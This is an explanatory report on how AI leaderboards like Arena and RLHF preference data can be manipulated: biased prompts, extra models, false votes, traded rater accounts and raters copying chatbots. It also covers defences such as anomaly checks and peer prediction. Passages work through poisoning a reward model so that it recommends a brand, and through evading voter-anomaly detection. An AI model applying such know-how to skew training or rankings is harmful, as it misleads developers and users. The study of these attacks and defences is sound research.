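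Attackers can raise a model's leaderboard rank while judging every answer honestly if they ask mostly about a subject or language it is unusually good at. Fleisig and colleagues found that choosing prompts this way could lift a model by up to 15 places, and in some cases 500 prompts were enough to change its rank. Attackers could also submit extra models that make the target look better. Combining the two methods raised one model by 45 places. The same problem could affect reward data if raters write their own prompts, because checking their judgments wouldn't reveal anything wrong.

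Rankings can also be fragile without any manipulation. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) showed that removing 0.003% of the votes, or one or two in 50,000, could change which model came first. This was mainly because the top two models were almost tied. A ranking from MT-bench, which uses expert raters and carefully written prompts, was harder to change. The paper's method also identifies the votes that affect the ranking most, so an operator could check those by hand.

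### Arena's defences

Before the study by Huang, Nasr and colleagues, Arena used bot protection, limits on how often people could vote, and software to detect malicious users. While working with the researchers, it began adding logins and reCAPTCHA, a test meant to tell people from bots. Its operators said then that they knew of no attempts to manipulate the ranking. Some attempts may have gone unnoticed, and the flagged votes that Driss and colleagues used came from Arena.

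These defences work mainly by making attacks more expensive. Huang, Nasr and colleagues estimate that without them an attack would cost about $440, nearly all of it for the software that recognises the target model. Rejecting repeated prompts would add about $2.20 per round. Moving a model from second place to first would then cost roughly $99,000, unless its answers were easy to recognise regardless of the prompt. An attacker could still pay real people to vote, as bribers do in token voting.

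Software that looks for unusual voters is easier to evade, because an attacker can consult the public ranking and vote like everyone else on pairs that don't matter to the attack. Accounts on Community Notes can build up a misleading record in a similar way. Arena could publish slightly inaccurate rankings and look for voters whose choices match the errors, but this would also mislead honest readers.

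Min and colleagues tested another defence, which discards votes for a model that usually loses to its opponent. The strictest version reduced one attack's gain from ten places to six. It would also discard honest votes from people with unusual tastes, or from anyone who saw a weak model give a good answer. Judging raters by how often they agree with the majority has the same problem.

To counter attacks that involve adding models, Fleisig and colleagues propose giving more weight to wins by strong models. This reduced the largest possible gain from 15 places to 8, but the average gain rose from 2.74 places to 2.81. To counter biased prompts, they suggest sorting prompts into groups and giving each group equal influence. Someone would still have to decide whether groups such as Hungarian and computer programming deserve the same weight.

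Arena's public documents don't make clear how strong its protections are now. In an older policy, the *Chatbot Arena Policy*, LMArena named Sybil attacks as a concern and promised statistical checks and optional logins. Under the April 2026 version, Arena lists a model only after it has at least 1,000 votes, collects fresh votes after a model's release if the earlier ones came from private testing, and publishes its ranking code and a log of changes to its methods. This version doesn't mention logins, bots or voting limits, though Arena may prefer not to describe its security in public.

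As on Community Notes, attackers can also use the data the site publishes. In Min and colleagues' most realistic test, an attacker with the full voting history raised models by about five places on average, while one who knew only the published scores raised them by about three.

### From rankings to behaviour

If someone casts a false vote on a leaderboard, the operator can delete it and recalculate the models' scores. A false choice in reward data is harder to correct. It can change how a model answers prompts that nobody has rated, and deleting it doesn't change a model that has already learned from it, so the developer may have to train the model again.

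Suppose a developer has 100,000 comparisons, and in 200 of them exactly one answer recommends a certain brand. Honest raters don't care about the brand and choose that answer 100 times, so the reward model learns to ignore the brand. If someone adds 100 false votes for the brand, the count becomes 200 to 100. If the reward model treats the recommendation as a separate feature, recommending the brand now raises an answer's reward by ln 2, or about 0.69. With β = 1, training then doubles the odds that the model will recommend the brand wherever it could do so.

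Those false votes make up only 0.1% of the data. In the tests by Fleisig and colleagues, even a small change in rank often took many more votes than that. But the ranking studies didn't train models on the altered votes, so we can't use their percentages to judge how much bad reward data a developer can tolerate.

The effect of bad labels also depends on how they are distributed. If 5% of all choices are reversed at random, an answer that 90% of raters prefer will appear to have 86% support. Its lead in reward falls from about 2.20 to 1.82, but it still scores higher than the alternative. If the reversed choices are instead all on one topic that makes up 5% of the data, the reward model learns the opposite of what people want on that topic.

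Reward data is in some ways harder to attack than a leaderboard. Anyone can visit Arena, write prompts and watch the ranking change, while a paid rater usually judges pairs that the developer chose and never learns what effect those judgments had. But votes intended to change a ranking could also end up in training data, because Arena shares conversations from tests of unreleased models with their developers to help improve the models.

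Driss and colleagues used learned weights to repair the damage from flagged Arena votes. Those weights depend on a small set of trusted judgements. If none of the judgements involves the brand in the example, the weights do little to help find the false votes for it.

Researchers could measure how much damage false votes do by reversing a growing share of labels, first at random and then on a single topic, and training a language model at each step. They would need to examine each language model's answers on that topic as well as the reward model's overall accuracy. In the brand example, only 0.2% of the original comparisons involve the brand, so getting every one of them wrong would lower the reward model's accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points.

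## How raters of reward data are recruited, paid and checked

How easily someone can plant false votes in reward data depends on who is allowed to rate and who picks the comparisons. Reddit lets anyone with an account vote. Reward data come from volunteers, people who happened to be using a chatbot, and paid workers whose applications were accepted.

### Hired raters, volunteers and users

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how the chipmaker Nvidia hired raters for a public dataset of 40,476 comparisons. Two contractors, Scale AI and Translated, supplied more than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions. Those who judged science answers needed a relevant degree, and those who judged code needed experience as software engineers. Raters compared two answers on a scale that ran from the first being "much better" to the second being "much better", and explained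 their choice in a sentence or two. They could search the internet but weren't allowed to use language models.

Open Assistant, an earlier dataset, relied on volunteers, as does Arena. Wang and colleagues consider Open Assistant's data poor, partly because it had few quality controls. Ordinary users also contribute ratings by clicking hearts and thumbs, and ChatGPT sometimes shows people two answers and asks which they prefer. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presumes that OpenAI trains reward models on these choices.

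| | Hired raters | Arena visitors | Chatbot users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can take part | Applicants who meet the entry requirements | Anyone | Anyone who uses the chatbot |
| Identity checks | Often an identity document, phone number and tax details | Bot protection and some logins, though current rules are unclear | Only what the chatbot asks of all its users |
| Payment | An hourly wage or a fee per task | None | None |
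| Whether they see other people's votes | Usually not | Not on the same pair, but the overall ranking is public | Usually not |
| Who chooses what they rate | The developer | The visitor writes the prompt and the site picks the models | The user writes the prompt and decides whether to react |

The last row makes the most difference to an attacker. In the earlier example, a brand appeared in 200 of 100,000 comparisons, and 100 false votes were enough to make a model recommend it. A hired rater given 25 random comparisons has about a 5% chance of seeing the brand. An attacker would need about 2,000 hired raters to cast 100 false votes, whereas a chatbot user can ask about the brand a hundred times in an afternoon.

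### Wages and borrowed accounts

Pay varies widely. *InterMT* (2025), a dataset from Peking University, employed 30 full-time raters at $8.56 to $10.23 an hour, when Beijing's minimum wage was $3.66. *JudgmentBench* (2026) paid many of its legal experts $100 to $150 an hour, while others took part through their law firms' pro bono programmes for no extra pay. By October 2026 recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for attorneys, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* found that on 4 December rates for work in law, medicine and finance ranged from $24 an hour on the lowest-paying platform to $300 on the highest.

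Hired raters' wages don't depend on how good the resulting model is, so they have no equivalent of a token holder's stake. They can lose their jobs, though, which makes them careful about whatever the employer checks. Raters paid per task can double their hourly earnings by spending half as long on each one. Casilli (2025), in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing*, quotes a newspaper report on a rater of Google's models who had to complete dozens of tasks a day, with ten minutes for each.

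Raters often don't know whose model they are training. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) describes a writer who took work through Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to train AI. She had to accept a background check and install monitoring software, but her managers referred to the developer only as "the client". This secrecy makes it harder for a rater to favour or sabotage a particular company's model.

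Employers may not know who their raters are either. Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI, asks for an identity document, a verified phone number and tax information. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* found people on Facebook and WhatsApp trading accounts that had already passed these checks. The buyers live in countries where Outlier pays less and use a proxy service to appear to be in Europe or North America. Some account owners instead let someone else do the work and share the pay with them. One man in Kenya said Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts.

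AlgorithmWatch didn't measure how common account trading is, and some of the traders were probably just swindlers. One took $100 from an AlgorithmWatch reporter and never handed over an account. Outlier replied that every contributor must pass identity verification and that it monitors behaviour for fraud.

Most people who buy rater accounts presumably want wages, not influence over a model. But their purchases make reliability scores less trustworthy, because a score earned by one person may be applied to another person's votes. A buyer with several accounts can also pass as several independent raters. Assigning comparisons to accounts at random limits the damage. If one person controlled 40 of 6,400 accounts and four random accounts rated each of 40,000 comparisons, that person would have two or more votes on only about nine comparisons.

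### How many people rate the same pair

Three to five people rated each comparison in Nvidia's dataset. Wang and colleagues kept the three ratings that agreed most and dropped the comparison if even those three were far apart. Suppose five people give −2, −2, −1, 2 and 3, where negative numbers favour the first answer. The average of all five is 0, a tie. The filter keeps −2, −2 and −1. Their average is about −1.7, which rounds to −2, meaning the first answer is "better". In the weighted loss, this is like giving the other two raters a weight of 0 on that comparison.

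The dataset's agreement score is 0.89, where 1 is perfect, but the researchers attribute this partly to the filtering. Removing raters who disagree raises the score, so it isn't good evidence that the original group of raters agreed.

Other projects collected fewer judgments from each rater. For *Command A* (2025), the AI company Cohere used about 65 raters for each test of 800 comparisons, or about 12 comparisons per person if each pair had one rater. The ratings were used for evaluation rather than training.

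Estimating a rater's accuracy requires several people to judge the same items. If two raters have accuracies p and q and make mistakes independently on questions with two possible answers, the share a of items on which they agree satisfies

2a − 1 = (2p − 1)(2q − 1)

If two raters agree on 82% of items, each could be right 90% of the time, or one could always be right and the other right 82% of the time. Adding a third rater gives three agreement rates, which are enough to work out all three accuracies if every rater does better than chance. For example, if the third rater agrees with each of the others 58% of the time, the first two must be right 90% of the time and the third 60%. But an agreement rate based on 25 shared items is typically off by about 8 percentage points, so reliable accuracy estimates require many shared items.

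Bridging needs even more overlap in what raters judge, because it also has to estimate their viewpoints. On Community Notes, a note's score is the height of a line fitted through its ratings. If only one person has rated an item, any number of lines pass through that single point, so the algorithm can't separate the item's quality from the person's taste. It also can't place raters on a scale of viewpoints if they never rate the same items.

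The average Community Notes note had 92 ratings. At four ratings per comparison, Nvidia's dataset would have about 25 ratings per person. If the contractors had assigned work at random, about one in 85 pairs of raters would have judged any of the same comparisons. The real overlap was probably higher, since specialists worked within their own subjects and some people surely rated far more than others. A method can still compare each person with everyone else who rated the same items, but 25 ratings is in the range where Goyal and colleagues' sensitivity estimates were unreliable.

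If a team of 30 people rates 10,000 comparisons, with three people rating each one, any two of them will have about 69 comparisons in common. That's enough to estimate their accuracy fairly well, but 30 people in one city are a poor sample of a model's users. If 6,000 people did the same work, each would rate only five comparisons, and hardly any two people would share one. The developer could ask everyone to rate the same 20 extra comparisons, but that would take 600 more ratings from the small team and 120,000 from the large one, four times as many as the original project.

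All of these methods need a record of who gave each rating. Liu and colleagues describe PRISM as unusually useful for this because it includes details about each of its 1,500 participants from 75 countries. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) say in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that datasets open to outside analysis often have timestamps but don't reliably have rater identifiers. Weights for single comparisons, like those of Driss and colleagues, don't need rater identifiers.

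Even a developer that keeps rater identifiers may have trouble telling which ones belong to the same person, because one person could work for several data suppliers under different identifiers. SOMO, a Dutch research organisation, connected Amazon with 18 data suppliers and Google and Microsoft with 15 each.

Outsiders know much less about private reward data than about public datasets. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that every company assessed in 2023 was opaque about data labour, though several clarified in 2024 that they didn't use any. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* still calls the industry "systemically opaque" about training data. We therefore can't assume that the companies behind the leading models collect one or three ratings per comparison, or that their raters judge enough of the same items for bridging.

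### Raters who ask a chatbot

A rater who copies a language model's choice adds little human judgement to the data. The best evidence on how often this happens is *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), which used the ChatGPT histories of 408 people who did paid research studies on the platform Prolific and matched the times of their chats with 712,930 submissions. About 68% of the participants had used ChatGPT for a study at least once, but it contributed to only 1% of submissions. Just 21 people accounted for 64% of those ChatGPT-assisted submissions.

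Researchers accepted and paid for 99.6% of the AI-assisted submissions, about the same rate as for other submissions. They paid for all 60 assisted submissions where the instructions visibly banned AI. About half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or other short answers, which Prolific's AI detector doesn't check.

The true rate could be higher than 1%, because most of these people also used other chatbots, or lower, because the study included only weekly users of ChatGPT. The figure covers all kinds of research on one platform, not reward data in particular. People used AI more in studies that took longer or paid better, so the rate could be higher among experts who do long, well-paid comparisons.

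*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) reports that 44 of 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowdworkers had seen signs of AI use. This is compatible with the previous finding, though it seems to show a much larger problem. If 1% of submissions involve AI, a study with 200 independent submissions has an 87% chance of including at least one. But most of the signs the researchers relied on, such as a generic style, appear only in written text. When a rater just chooses between two answers, there is little to check except how long the choice took.

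Futurism, citing documents obtained by the magazine *Inc.*, reports that some raters on a Scale AI project for Google in 2023 and 2024 submitted gibberish, false information and text generated by GPT. Many of them still got paid.

*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) treats raters who copy the same language model as colluders, since their answers match without any human judgement. It proposes a version of peer prediction that accounts for this copying. The employer asks a language model to judge some of the same pairs, then scores raters separately on the pairs where the model chose A and those where it chose B. Within each group, raters gain a point for matching a colleague's answer on the same pair and lose a point for matching a colleague's answer on a different pair.

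Suppose the model chose A on a group of pairs. Careful raters prefer A on 70% of these and B on 30%, and two careful raters agree on 80%. Their answers on different pairs would match 58% of the time by chance (0.7² + 0.3²). Subtracting this from their agreement on the same pair gives a careful rater an average score of 0.80 − 0.58 = 0.22. A rater who copies the model always answers A, which matches a careful rater 70% of the time on both the same pair and different pairs, so the copier scores 0. Two copiers also score 0 when compared with each other, because they always match in both cases.

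The method works only if several people rate each pair, each person rates many pairs, and the employer's language model behaves much like the one the raters copied. In tests on two datasets of subjective labels, it was more robust than the other methods compared at detecting simulated cheats who sometimes copied a model or answered at random. Zhang and colleagues concede that it may take many answers checked by other means to catch people who form an opinion first and then decide whether to copy. An honest person who happened to share all the model's opinions would also score zero.

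Some employers deliberately show raters an AI's suggestions. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) tested this with 410 people. The suggestions made them more confident but no faster, and moved their labels towards the model's. A developer who used those labels to evaluate the same model would overestimate its performance.

### Tired raters and distressed raters

Even honest raters don't always apply the same standard. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) looks at people who sorted small photographs into ten categories. Average accuracy was 94.9%, but one person was nearly perfect for about 120 images and then got sharply worse. Another, who passed the attention checks, became less accurate in the second half of the session and then partly recovered. The researchers picked these two because their accuracy changed, so they aren't typical.

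*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) found a possible sign of fatigue in three people who labelled the sentiment of texts. Over seven batches, their average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4–1.5 labels to 1.7–1.9, mainly because of two of the raters. Agreement among the three fell most steeply in the batches where long runs became more common.

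A single weight per rater can't reflect such changes. Suppose someone judges 120 pairs correctly and then guesses on 80 more. They are right about 80% of the time overall, so all 200 judgements get a weight of ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4, when the first 120 should get more and the rest should get zero. To detect the change, a developer needs timestamps and some repeated or checked items late in the session. Ghafouri and colleagues say that widely used reward datasets rarely have the same person rate an answer twice. They also found that demographics, ideology and personality hardly predicted who would be inconsistent, so recruiters can't use those traits to screen out inconsistent raters.

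Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that raters distressed by spending their days reading about abuse or suicide may come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and postpone practical advice. If a share f of ratings comes from such raters, and distress raises their chance of choosing the comforting answer by δ, the overall chance rises by f × δ. With f at 20% and δ at 15 percentage points, ratings that would have split evenly between two answers instead favor the comforting one 53 to 47. At β = 1, training would raise the odds of the comforting answer by about 13%.

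Collecting more ratings under the same conditions wouldn't remove this bias, and agreement checks wouldn't reveal it if everyone shared it. Shared conditions also make ratings less informative. If people work in groups of n and the correlation between colleagues' judgements is ρ, a project needs 1 + (n − 1)ρ times as many raters to get the same precision as with independent raters. With groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, this factor is 20.9, so 1,000 raters give the same precision as about 48 independent ones.

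These numbers are illustrative, and the paper includes no tests on raters. Most of its evidence of distress comes from content moderators, not from people who compare answers. The two jobs can overlap. Casilli quotes a Google rater who was hired as a generalist but ended up only flagging violent and sexual material. But that doesn't show that the work changed her preferences.

The paper also proposes an audit that would send 200 prompts to several models and measure how quickly and strongly they offer comfort. Its planned pilot compares three versions of one open model, Tulu 3 8B. GPT-4o, not people, supplied the preference ratings for the newly generated comparisons used to train Tulu. The pilot could therefore show whether the measurements work, but not whether distressed raters affect a model. A direct test would have the same people rate the same pairs of responses before and after a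 stretch of distressing work, or compare their ratings with those of colleagues doing other work.

### What the developer is asking raters to do

Weighting raters by accuracy makes sense only if their ratings can be right or wrong. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that raters might have: extending the designers' own judgement to more cases, providing evidence about something, and exercising authority on behalf of the public.

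When raters are meant to apply the designers' judgement, they are accurate if they agree with the designers. OpenAI's researchers said they were aligning InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, to their own preferences, and they tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Raters can agree with each other and still be wrong, as when four choose A and the designers choose B. Each rater's weight should therefore depend on how often they match the designers' answers to gold questions, not on how often they agree with other raters.

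Weighting raters by accuracy works best when they are judging facts. The correct dose of a medicine doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, so when raters check the dose a chatbot has given, a pharmacist who is right 90% of the time should count for more than someone who is right 60% of the time. Dawid and Skene designed their method for this kind of problem.

Raters can also provide evidence about what the public thinks, for instance whether most people would find a joke offensive. For this purpose, individual accuracy matters less than whether the group resembles the public. Suppose people over 60 are 25% of the public but only 5% of raters. A polling company would give each of them a weight of 5 and everyone else a weight of about 0.79. This corrects the balance but adds noise, because the result depends heavily on a few people. By a standard formula, 100 raters weighted this way are about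 as informative as 54 chosen in the right proportions.

When raters have authority, their votes settle a question because of who the raters are, not because they are likely to be right. Coyne compares such raters to a "mini-legislature". The paper's example is whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or decline to answer. There is a fact about who won, but Coyne thinks the public should help decide whether a chatbot should take a stand on a politically disputed question.

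Suppose a representative panel has 100 members, 30 of whom usually lose votes 70 to 30. A program that estimates accuracy from agreement with other members rates the 30 as unreliable and halves their weight. On the next question, 25 of the other 70 side with them, so they should win 55 to 45. Instead they lose 45 to 40 because of how they voted on other questions. This wrongs the 30, whose equal say never depended on being right, whereas giving the pharmacist more weight wrongs nobody. The developer could still remove fake accounts and people who hadn't read the answers, using checks that don't depend on anyone's opinions.

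Few existing raters could claim this kind of authority. Coyne argues that it requires a random or representative panel and a developer willing to be bound by the result. Nvidia chose many of its raters for their expertise, and chatbot users decide for themselves whether to rate responses. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that about half of OpenAI's crowdworkers were Filipino or Bangladeshi. A developer that picks raters because they agree with its staff, then presents the results as the public's choice, would be shifting responsibility for its own decisions onto the raters.

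Instructions often leave the rater's role unclear. OpenAI asked the InstructGPT raters to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", without saying whether to apply company policy, public opinion or their own standards. Companies may also define the role differently. Anthropic's researchers let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and didn't remove people for disagreeing. Coyne thinks such instructions may partly explain why raters often disagree. If so, a program that estimates reliability from agreement would mark raters down for understanding the job differently.

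Coyne recommends separate processes for different questions. Designers could decide on tone, experts could check facts, and a representative panel could handle political disputes. Each process could weight its raters differently. But the developer still has to combine the results into the reward that trains the model, and decide how much the panel's verdict counts when it conflicts with the designers' or the experts'.
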